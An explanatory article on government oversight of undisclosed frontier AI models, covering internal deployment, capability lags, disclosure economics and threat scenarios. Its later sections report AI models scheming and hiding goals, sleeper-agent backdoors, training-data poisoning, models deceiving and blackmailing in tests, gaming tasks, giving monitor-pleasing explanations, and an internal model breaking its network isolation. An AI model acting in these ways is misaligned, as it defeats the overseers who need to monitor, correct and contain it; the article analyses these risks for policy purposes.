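# Government oversight of secret AI development: how officials can be left uninformed, and what keeps them informed

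## What is a secret AI programme, and who in government needs to know about it?

Government oversight of secret AI development is the effort by public officials to learn about, and where necessary restrain, AI systems that companies have built but not shown to the outside world. It concerns a few *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT, and it can be usable long before the product goes on sale. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on the American case, said this gap was usually months long and objected that policymakers had no way to track what the companies held in the meantime.

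Much of this secrecy is ordinary business, and carmakers also keep their prototypes private. But unlike a prototype car, an unreleased AI model may already be writing its owner's software and running the experiments that shape its successor, and a thief who copies it has the complete system. The phrase "secret AI programme" covers anything from a product six weeks from launch to a system that a company never intends to disclose. Most known cases involve systems close to launch, as one would expect, because those meant to stay secret are less likely to come to light.

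### One model, from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example because Anthropic has published dates for it in its *System Card* (2026). A system card is a long document of test results that a developer releases with a new model.

While a model is in training, normally only employees know about it, and perhaps not all of them. In this case, early signs suggested that the model had very strong general abilities, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's computer systems when staff used it. Anthropic therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before allowing wide use. The review went well, and Anthropic made an early version available inside the company on 24 February 2026.

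Internal deployment had begun. At this stage, staff in general know about a model, but people outside the company may not, and what staff know about it also changes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later, monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review had ended. If Anthropic had briefed a government in full on 24 February, the briefing would have been honest but would have missed the most important findings, because nobody had them yet. Readers of the company's public Risk Reports had even less information, since the latest one before the launch covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, a markedly weaker model.

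Before the launch, Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, to examine it for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. From then on, at least some officials knew about the model.

On 7 April, six weeks after wide internal use began, Anthropic released the model to partner organisations that maintain important software, for security work only. It restricted access because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anyone could now read the company's description of the model, but only the partners and the testers could check it.

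Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. The model it later launched in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, is a new one, as Anthropic (2026) explained in the system card for that pair. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates the last stage, public release, though events happened in a different order. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still internal, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, the level above "high" in its own safety framework. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, so the public heard within a day. OpenAI added that it "will work with" government agencies to test the model, which leaves open whether any official knew more that morning than the public did.

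OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first and that paying customers and software developers would follow "in the coming days". Two days before the release, OpenAI had said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would reserve advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers and give defenders wider access later. Customers who test the public version therefore do not see everything the model can do.

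### Internal deployment and undisclosed models

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. Kwon and Casper also require the system to be doing tasks and producing value, so a model that is still being built does not count.

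Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" inside the company, even if customers can also use it. These tasks are AI research, engineering, generating training data, testing other models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. A misaligned model that helps train its successor could poison the training data whether or not it is also available to customers. They propose a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer can use.

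Under the exclusive definition, Astra's internal deployment ended in September, when customers got access to it. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, it continued, provided that OpenAI's staff kept using Astra for research. A reporting rule based on exclusive use would let a developer stop reporting on a model at launch, even though the model kept doing the same work inside the company, so Charnock and colleagues seem to be right on this point. The exclusive definition does capture a real difference, as they acknowledge. Outsiders can examine a released model themselves, but it is much harder for them to judge what an unreleased one can do, or what a thief could do with it.

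*Internal deployment* is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders also have access. An *undisclosed model* is one whose existence or capabilities are unknown outside that company.

A model can be at least partly disclosed before it is released, and a released model can have an undisclosed internal version. Mythos Preview was no longer wholly undisclosed once the first outside tester received it, but its internal deployment continued. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. As AI Frontiers noted, the public knew the model existed but would wait months to use it. Kwon and Casper note that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions of released models for their own research, which comply with any request, and that companies may connect internal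 systems to private code and let them launch training runs. An official who has tested only the public chatbot has not tested these internal systems. The literature has not settled whether an internal version counts as the same model under the same name or as an undisclosed one, and it may not settle this, since developers can retrain internal systems continuously, with no fixed versions.

### Confidential, concealed, classified

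Ordinary commercial confidentiality covers the details of a project that is known to exist. A developer may not want rivals to learn how it divides its computing power or that it has begun a large new training run, and a description of its safeguards would help people who want to get round them. Charnock and colleagues take these concerns seriously and answer that a company can publish a summary and send the sensitive details to a regulator through secure channels, as firms in other industries do. The government can then still learn everything it needs to know.

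When a company conceals a project's existence, officials can't ask about it, and the company can keep them unaware without lying. Kwon and Casper discuss a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let officials demand a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But officials would first have to know which company to investigate, and a purely internal system gives them no outward sign that it exists. Deliberate concealment differs from mere silence in intent, which may matter a great deal to a court afterwards, but both leave officials equally uninformed at the time.

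Under state classification, the government itself keeps the secret, restricting information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The developer may have told the government everything, but legislators, courts, other agencies and the public are not informed.

Governments also withhold information about AI without formally classifying it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. In the same month, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described officials and companies working on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* covers a "trusted partner" programme that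 gives selected companies the most advanced models before the public gets them, so a company on that list could be using a model that no senator has heard of.

### Which officials?

One government office can learn about a model without the others finding out, so saying that "the government" knew or did not know about it leaves out which offices knew.

Among those in government who need to know, the technical agencies usually come first. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though nearly all the literature uses the old name. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The National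 Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, intercepts communications and protects sensitive government systems. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Stix and colleagues list further AI institutes in Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The investigation also found that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

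Ministers and presidents depend on such agencies but may not know what they have found. The American administration has been moving AI work closer to the president. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the Force, a new group that coordinates federal work on AI, answers to President Trump and his chief of staff. Critics of the CAISI arrangement fear that political staff will mute the findings, while others hope that it will bring the agency attention and money. They could both be right, but reporting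 more directly to the president will not keep Congress informed if the agency no longer publishes.

Legislators are the easiest group to leave out. In January 2026 a British minister was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access to their newest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament was therefore not told which models the institute had seen. In August the US Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. After press reports that AI company employees were alarmed about unreleased models, Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from them directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*.

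State officials can learn about an AI model before national officials do, and may hold documents about it that no member of Congress has read. California and New York require developers to file confidential summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers' private reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's Department of Financial Services.

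Governments of other countries also need to know. The operating systems and browsers in which Mythos Preview found flaws are used almost everywhere, so a health ministry in Nairobi had much the same reason to want a warning as one in Washington. A government without its own testing institute finds out from the company, an ally or the news.

Anyone who has to do something about a secret model presumably needs to know about it, but only as much as the task requires. A testing agency needs the model itself, with its safeguards off. A president doesn't need the test logs, but does need a clear judgement early enough to use it. Legislators rarely need the details of one system, but to write sensible law and tell whether an agency is doing its job, they need to know that such systems exist and whether the agency has access to them. A foreign government might need only a list of software to repair.

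### Knowing, understanding and being able to act

An official who ought to know about a model can fail to oversee it for several easily confused reasons. She may lack the information, have it but be unable to tell what it means, or understand it but lack the power to act.

Kwon and Casper are mainly concerned that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. Even with complete information, regulators would still have to interpret it. Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos Preview had crossed the company's threshold for automated research, which means compressing two years of progress into one. It concluded that the model had not, but held that view "with less confidence than for any prior model". A small agency with only a summary of the results will not be more certain than the people who built the system and watched it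 work every day.

In both cases above, the companies made the important decisions. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, and said explicitly that even its own safety policy did not require it to. OpenAI also chose to pause some of its internal work on Astra. Had either company decided to press on, even a fully informed official would have needed separate legal power to stop it. Under the congressional bill that Kwon and Casper examined, enforcement would begin only when a company released a system to outsiders, so officials could know all about an internal model and have nothing to enforce. The voluntary safety pact that President Trump asked AI companies to join in September 2026 has a related weakness, since his administration, as ABC News noted, has not said how it will monitor what the companies do.

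A duty to report gives officials only information. To understand it, they also need staff, money and access to the model, and to act on it they need power granted by a statute or a contract. Information, understanding and power tend to depend on one another. A legislature is unlikely to grant powers over systems it has no evidence of, and an agency without those powers may never get the evidence, which Kwon and Casper call a circular problem.

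## How far ahead of public systems are the ones inside AI companies, and why does it matter?

The few published estimates put the lead of internal systems at two months or slightly more, on thin evidence. *Under the Radar*, a July 2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, put undisclosed models "about two months ahead of the public frontier" in early 2026. It did not explain how it reached that figure, or which capabilities and companies it had compared. It attributed the gap to the weeks staff need after training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it at important tasks. The paper's one dated example is OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later, which is twice the paper's estimate. Because OpenAI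 had already announced it, o3 was not strictly undisclosed during those months.

*How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a similar figure but answers a different question. Buck asked how far into the future he would have to see to learn as much as a job at a frontier developer would teach him. His median guess was 2.5 months, and company staff he asked gave similar answers. He most wanted to know how companies train their models to behave, and he thought that staff now learn about capabilities not much sooner than outsiders do. Buck also hears a good deal of industry gossip, so an official with fewer friends in the industry is presumably further behind than he is.

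Individual cases give firmer numbers, though the dates do not all mark the same events.

| Model | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | end of main training | public release | about 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023, when an early form existed | release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| o3 | announcement, December 2024 | release, April 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | announcement, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
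| GPT-6 Astra | cyber warning, 7 August 2026 | first release, 3 September 2026 | 4 weeks |

The GPT-4 and o1 figures come from Buck. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, gives a gap of six months for GPT-4, counting from when staff could use it. The table omits OpenAI's 2025 mathematics-olympiad model because AI Frontiers gave no release date for it.

The lags seem to have fallen from ten months to four weeks. Some of that drop is probably real, but the two most recent rows understate the lag. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so its six weeks end at an announcement. Astra's four weeks begin at an announcement, and OpenAI's staff had the model before then. No row shows the interval that matters most to a government, from the day staff start to rely on a model to the day a responsible official hears of it. For Mythos Preview, that interval was shorter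 than six weeks because government testers had the model before the launch. The dates in the table are not enough to determine it for the other four.

In two later cases, the lead of internal systems over public ones has no end date yet. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a routine risk report that it had an internal "Model 2" better than the strongest model it then offered, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). On 24 November, Axios published Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources to describe systems that staff thought too dangerous to release. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, summarizing that report, describes the unreleased models as "reportedly far more capable" than the public ones. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with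 unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, an Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

"Far more capable" is imprecise, and some of these sources want training to stop, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that helped write it, so this is a rare case in which outsiders can test a claim about an unreleased system.

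Nobody can calculate how far ahead a company's internal systems are if it has no public product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model. The America First Policy Institute concludes that the US government has no visibility into the company, which slightly overstates the case because a company can brief officials without selling anything. But an official who assumed that the most advanced internal systems were two months ahead of the best public model would miss Safe Superintelligence.

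### What is a two-month lead worth?

Converting a lead in months into a difference in capability requires assuming a pace of progress. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months multiplies it by 2^(*L*/*D*).

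Suppose the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months. A two-month lead then multiplies that length by 2^(1/2), or about 1.4, and a four-month lead doubles it. If the best public model can manage tasks that take a person ten hours, a model two months ahead can manage tasks of about fourteen hours, and one four months ahead can manage tasks of twenty. Mythos Preview's six weeks give a factor of about 1.3.

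The size of the gap depends heavily on the doubling time. In August 2025, AI Frontiers used a doubling time of roughly seven months, taken from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. At that pace, a two-month lead amounts to a factor of only 1.2, and o1's ten-month lead to a factor of about 2.7. If the doubling time were four months, the same ten-month lead would amount to a factor of 5.7.

The formula also assumes smooth progress, whereas companies finish models one at a time. The actual lead probably jumps when a new model finishes training and drops when the company releases it. An average lead of two months could mean almost no lead in March and a four-month lead in May, so an official who asks only about the average could badly misjudge the lead on any given day.

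Time horizons are also a poor measure of danger. They come mainly from software tasks, so they don't show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A fifty per cent success rate may be useless to an engineer but high enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A factor of 1.4 might make no practical difference, or it might be enough for a model to break into a system that its predecessor could not. The calculation also covers only the model, while staff may have a version that never refuses a request and more computing power to run it on than any customer could buy. A government might therefore urgently need to know about a model that is only a week ahead, but could safely ignore a six-month lead in a harmless skill such as writing poetry.

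### Will the lead grow?

AI Frontiers argues that the gap will widen, because a company has little reason to sell its rivals a tool that speeds up its own research. In this argument, an internal model makes the company's researchers faster, so the company pulls ahead, feels less pressure to release anything, and keeps its next model to itself for longer. The next model is even better at research, so the lead grows again. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic and expect companies to reduce outside access as it develops.

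The gap could also grow even if the delay before release stayed the same. If AI doubled the speed of research, and the time horizon then doubled every two months instead of every four, the same two-month delay would put internal systems ahead of public ones by a factor of 2 instead of 1.4.

Some evidence suggests that internal models speed up work. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product, Codex, as writing that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that his team had brought some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human working day. The America First Policy Institute notes that Anthropic staff reported writing eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had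 on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it.

All of these figures come from companies that sell AI programming tools. They mostly measure activity, and producing eight times as much code does not mean making eight times as many discoveries. The company that reported the eightfold increase in code did not claim even a twofold increase in the speed of research, and it judged that Mythos Preview had not reached that threshold. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly says that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but that how much it will accelerate capabilities is "less clear".

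Sottiaux's remark also counts against the rest of the argument, because OpenAI kept what he called its biggest advantage to itself for only weeks before it began releasing Astra. Buck attributes this to competition, saying OpenAI "probably can't afford to sit on a leading model for seven months anymore". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, lists other pressures towards openness, including the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Despite these pressures, half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only 20% expected a public release, though the group is small and these are only expectations.

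The same study raises the possibility that companies might instead sell a weaker version and keep the full one for themselves. This seems the most likely outcome, since it brings in revenue without giving rivals the stronger model. Release dates would then be a poor guide to the gap between public and internal systems, because the public would get each new model on time but never its full capabilities.

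The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap is "likely widening", because companies now give trusted customers a model before they give it to the public. Buck expects the information advantage of company staff to shrink in the near term. Both could be right, because the public may wait longer to use a model but hear about it sooner. Hearing about it matters more for government oversight, and Buck's case is stronger on that point. But he adds that if one company's AI gave it a comfortable lead, it would no longer need to release models quickly to keep up. Competition therefore keeps the gap short only while the race is close, and a comfortable lead is the situation that worries people most. According to Yeni Şafak's account of the November report, staff at both companies are already debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

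### Policy set on outdated facts

Whenever a company delays disclosing a better model, officials make rules for the older one. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after learning that users could get around their safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. It named only those two models, according to the America First Policy Institute, which relied on a reportedly leaked text. Some reports suggest that a successor finished training in late June. If so, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could have been barred from Mythos 5 but free to use a stronger model.

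The mismatch was brief, because Commerce began to ease the controls on 26 June, and the institute does not claim that it caused any harm. A two-month lag matters more for fast decisions than for slow ones. Congress rarely passes a law in two months, so a statute will be out of date whatever companies disclose. But if a new model can find flaws in hospital systems, two months' warning may be enough time to fix many of them. AI Frontiers proposes using the period before release as this kind of "adaptation buffer".

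Disclosure by American companies would solve only part of the problem. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior US officials, including some on the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then reproduced OpenAI's advance in reasoning and caught national security officials off guard. Although OpenAI led the field, it had no more insight into DeepSeek's internal work than the officials it had briefed.

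### Theft of a model the government has never seen

In this scenario, a foreign intelligence service breaks into a developer's network, copies the weights of an undisclosed model and uses the model for cyberattacks. Defenders have never worked with anything as capable, so they have had no chance to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. If the stolen model were public, defenders would at least have the same tool.

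There is good evidence that China has a motive to steal unreleased American models and that the companies' security is imperfect. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood cited an estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* also treats internal models as targets for Chinese theft and sabotage. AI Frontiers notes that Google placed its Gemini 2.5 model at level two of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which only level five is meant to stop the world's best attackers. It also notes that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and that a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal xAI models in 2025. Neither incident was a theft of weights,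 and AI Frontiers cites no confirmed theft of an undisclosed frontier model. The rest of the scenario is plausible but conjectural.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much secrecy adds to the loss. With a four-month doubling time, a thief who is seven months behind the best public model gains a factor of about 3.4 by stealing it, and about 4.8 by stealing a model two months further ahead. Most of the gain comes from stealing any frontier model at all, but stealing an undisclosed one also puts the thief ahead of the defenders.

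Secrecy also protects a model to some extent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They allegedly used thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges. Outsiders cannot do this to a model they cannot reach, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some security through obscurity. But METR adds that a company can end the risks of internal use by switching a model off, whereas the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. A model that a company has shelved as too dangerous is therefore still worth stealing, and officials may not know it needs guarding.

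### Misuse by insiders, or a grab for power

Employees can use an undisclosed model before anyone outside the company has prepared for what it can do. The America First Policy Institute says they typically have unrestricted access. It worries chiefly that Beijing might recruit Chinese nationals on the research staff to automate attacks on American infrastructure. It estimates that Chinese nationals make up "perhaps as much as 50%" of researchers, but that figure is rough, and nationality is a crude guide to who will misuse a model. METR warns that any employee might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and that a test shortly before release comes too late to prevent it. Employees' access is well attested, but neither METR nor the institute describes a case in which an employee used an undisclosed model for an attack.

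A company's leaders could attempt something more ambitious. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that automates its own research, causing its internal AI systems to improve very rapidly. The company gains economic and political power that outsiders can't see, and democratic institutions break down, gradually or suddenly. Seizing power normally requires help from many people, some of whom will refuse or expose the plan. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove that obstacle, and a government unaware of such systems would have no reason to take precautions. The company's own monitoring might catch a rogue engineer, but it is a weaker safeguard against executives because they control it.

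This scenario is almost entirely conjecture. It requires research to accelerate far more than the evidence so far supports, and leaders willing to use that acceleration in this way. But a government cannot easily wait for better evidence, because the first clear proof would be a successful attempt.

### Loss of control during automated AI research

Stix and colleagues' other main scenario can happen without anyone intending harm. A developer trains a model that picks up unintended goals and hides them, which researchers call scheming. Unaware of this, the developer uses the model for AI research, perhaps even safety research. The model gains access to computing power and code, avoids detection, and shapes its successors to share its goals.

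Parts of this have already happened in milder forms. AI Frontiers mentions models that technically completed tasks while defeating their purpose, and a set of Anthropic tests in which 16 leading models resorted to deception and even blackmail when it served their goals. Developers also use models for AI research. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because, by the company's own account, an internal research model had broken through the limits that isolated it from outside networks.

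The evidence that models hide their goals is weaker. In 2024, researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed every safety test and then misbehaved on a particular cue. This showed that tests can miss such behaviour, but the researchers had put it there themselves. The sources for the November Axios report say some internal models now leave out parts of their reasoning, or give explanations that satisfy human monitors but don't reflect how the model reached its answer. If that is right, it is closer to what Stix and colleagues fear. But the sources are anonymous, and a model may give a misleading explanation because training rewarded it, even if the model has no long-term aim.

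There is only indirect evidence for the last part, in which a model corrupts its successors. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which as few as 100 "poisoned" training examples, written by people, were enough to manipulate a model's output. None of these works reports a model doing this to its successor on its own initiative.

This harm is more likely when outsiders don't know about a model, because fewer people can notice the fault. Kwon and Casper observe that when a public model misbehaves, users complain and companies often respond with real improvements, whereas nobody outside can complain about an internal model. The developer's own staff can still catch problems, as OpenAI's did in September. But they work for a company racing its competitors, and some of them told Axios they feared their executives would put commercial interests first. Keeping the most dangerous models internal would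 protect the public from criminals who might misuse them, but those models would still do AI research, the work in which this harm arises, with fewer people watching.

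## Why does the information not reach the government by itself?

A government may be able to learn something from a developer's silence, but a well-known economic argument that it can learn everything this way fails for secret AI models. According to the argument, if companies can prove what they say and officials are suspicious enough, every company except the one with the worst news will come forward voluntarily, so no disclosure law is necessary. The reasons this fails for secret models explain much of why officials are uninformed.

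### Why silence should give everything away

The argument goes back to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) described a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot lie, perhaps because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proved that a buyer who considers the salesman's motives will assume the worst about anything left out, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Milgrom thought such models could also describe regulatory decisions.

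Suppose a developer has a new model with a danger level from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous), and all five levels are equally likely. Officials know that the model exists but don't know its level. The developer wants them to think the model is as safe as possible, and it can either prove the true level at no cost or say nothing.

If no company disclosed its level, officials could only guess the average, which is 3. A company at level 1 or 2 would look safer by disclosing, so it discloses. Officials can work this out, so they conclude that a silent company must be at level 3, 4 or 5 and raise their guess to 4. A company at level 3 now gains by disclosing. That leaves levels 4 and 5 and raises the guess to 4.5, so a company at level 4 discloses as well. Only a company at level 5 stays silent, and officials can infer its level from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

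Disclosure here is voluntary, but it depends on four conditions. Officials must know that there is something to disclose, and the company must have free and convincing proof. If the company stays silent, officials must draw the right conclusion and treat it worse as a result. Each of these conditions is doubtful for secret AI models.

### When there may be nothing to disclose

Milgrom pointed out that his proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold news that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) restates the case that made Dye's paper famous, in which people can pretend to have no evidence and those who really have none cannot prove it.

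Suppose the example also includes a 50% chance that the company has no new model, which counts as danger 0. If everyone stays silent, officials estimate the danger at half of 3, or 1.5. A company at level 1 still gains by disclosing. Once it does, the silent cases are "no model", with probability 0.5, and levels 2 to 5, with probability 0.1 each. The new estimate is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 0.9, or about 1.6. A company at level 2 or above looks safer if it says nothing, so the unravelling stops after one step. Officials who hear nothing then assume a danger of about 1.6, although one silent company in nine is at level 5.

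The result depends on how sure officials are that a model exists.

| Chance that there is no new model | Levels that disclose | Officials' estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 1, 2 and 3 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 1 and 2 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 70% | none | 0.9 |

Even a little doubt among officials lets companies keep the most dangerous models secret. A company at level 4 would come forward only if officials were more than about 95% sure that it had a new model. As their doubt grows, more companies stay silent, and officials worry less about silence.

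Dye's problem is most severe for a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has no product. Officials are never in much doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic have new models, since both are always training something. But the same problem arises with any fact that a company might not have. Even a large developer can plausibly claim that it has not yet tested a new model for a particular danger, or that it has found nothing so far. Such claims are believable because they are often true. Anthropic learned of Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour only after staff had begun to use the model.

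A company can also disclose only part of its information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives the example of a fund manager who shortens his trading record to leave out bad returns, which he can do because investors don't know when he began trading. A developer could similarly leave tests with bad results off a list if officials did not know how many tests it had run.

### Cost, proof and inaction

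The act of disclosing may also harm a company. Suppose that every company has a model, as in the first example, but that disclosing does as much harm as looking 1.25 levels more dangerous. Companies at levels 1 and 2 still disclose, and officials then guess 4 for the rest. For a company at level 3, disclosing would do as much harm as looking like a 4.25, so it doesn't disclose, and neither do companies at levels 4 and 5. This failure is milder than Dye's because the officials are at least alarmed.

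*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two problems by supposing that each company privately knows what disclosure would cost it. In a version adapted to the example, a company with danger *d* and disclosure cost *c* comes forward if *d* + *c* is no greater than *S*, the danger officials estimate when a company stays silent. *S* is the average danger of the companies that stay silent. If every *c* is zero, the result is complete unravelling. If companies that have a model face no cost and those without one face an infinite cost, the result is the same as Dye's.

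In practice, officials do not know *c* either. They cannot easily tell whether a company is silent because its model is dangerous or because its model is harmless but the training method is worth billions.

Bertomeu and colleagues also show that full disclosure is possible even when disclosing has a cost, contrary to a common belief. If the worst possible outcomes are bad enough, a company with moderately bad news will accept a high cost to avoid being mistaken for one with disastrous news. This should be encouraging for AI, where the worst outcomes people discuss are very bad. But the incentive works only if officials take those outcomes seriously enough to suspect every silent company of hiding one.

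Companies can also have difficulty proving their claims. If a company at level 5 could claim to be at level 1 and nobody could check, officials would learn nothing from the claim, even when it was true. A developer can prove that its model is able to break into a computer by having it do so. Proving that a model *cannot* do something is much harder, because the model may fail a test only because the test was poor. The safest companies, which are supposed to start the unravelling, therefore have the hardest claim to prove.

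Even officials who guess correctly may be unable to do anything about it. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) explain in *From Design to Disclosure* that people disclose information when whoever lacks it assumes the worst and then acts so that they gain nothing by concealing it. A tax office can do this by sending a high estimated bill to anyone who files no return. An AI agency that suspects a level 5 model cannot do the same if it has no power to inspect, fine or restrict anyone. A company at level 1 also gains nothing by proving its innocence to such an agency, which cannot treat it any worse for saying nothing.

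A very powerful agency may also be told nothing. Ali and colleagues study cases in which the informed side never gains by revealing everything. For example, a buyer who tells a monopolist the most she would pay is charged exactly that. The researchers show that many outcomes are possible in such cases, including complete silence. A developer might fear something similar if regulators responded to full disclosure with the strictest conditions it could bear. So disclosure has to leave a safe company better off than silence would.

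All of this assumes that people draw the right conclusions from silence, and often they don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple disclosure game. Those with information revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how wrong they had been. Officials are more expert than the volunteers but get less feedback, since a hidden model that causes no accident may never be discovered.

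Bad news can also come out late. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) models people who hold dated evidence about a changing situation. They reveal bad evidence only once it is too old to damage anyone's opinion of the present. A developer with the same incentives would report an alarming test result only after it had fixed or replaced the AI system. The report would be truthful and might be useful to researchers, but it would reach officials too late for them to act on that system.

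### Why internal use is especially hard to see

Officials can learn about a released model from its customers, reviewers and outside testers without asking the company. A model used only inside the company has none of these, and Kwon and Casper argue that three gaps in how governments write rules let internal use escape oversight.

They call one of these *information asymmetry*. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then demands documents, checks compliance, and punishes violations. With an internal model, the regulator gets stuck at the first step. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To show that a model is covered, the regulator needs to know its training compute, but it can compel the company to reveal that figure only after showing that the model is covered. Kwon and Casper conclude that under the proposed Artificial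 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a company could ignore its duties for years without detection unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

A legislature can partly solve this circular problem by requiring developers to register, so that officials know whom to ask. But a register of companies doesn't list their models, so officials may still not know what to ask for.

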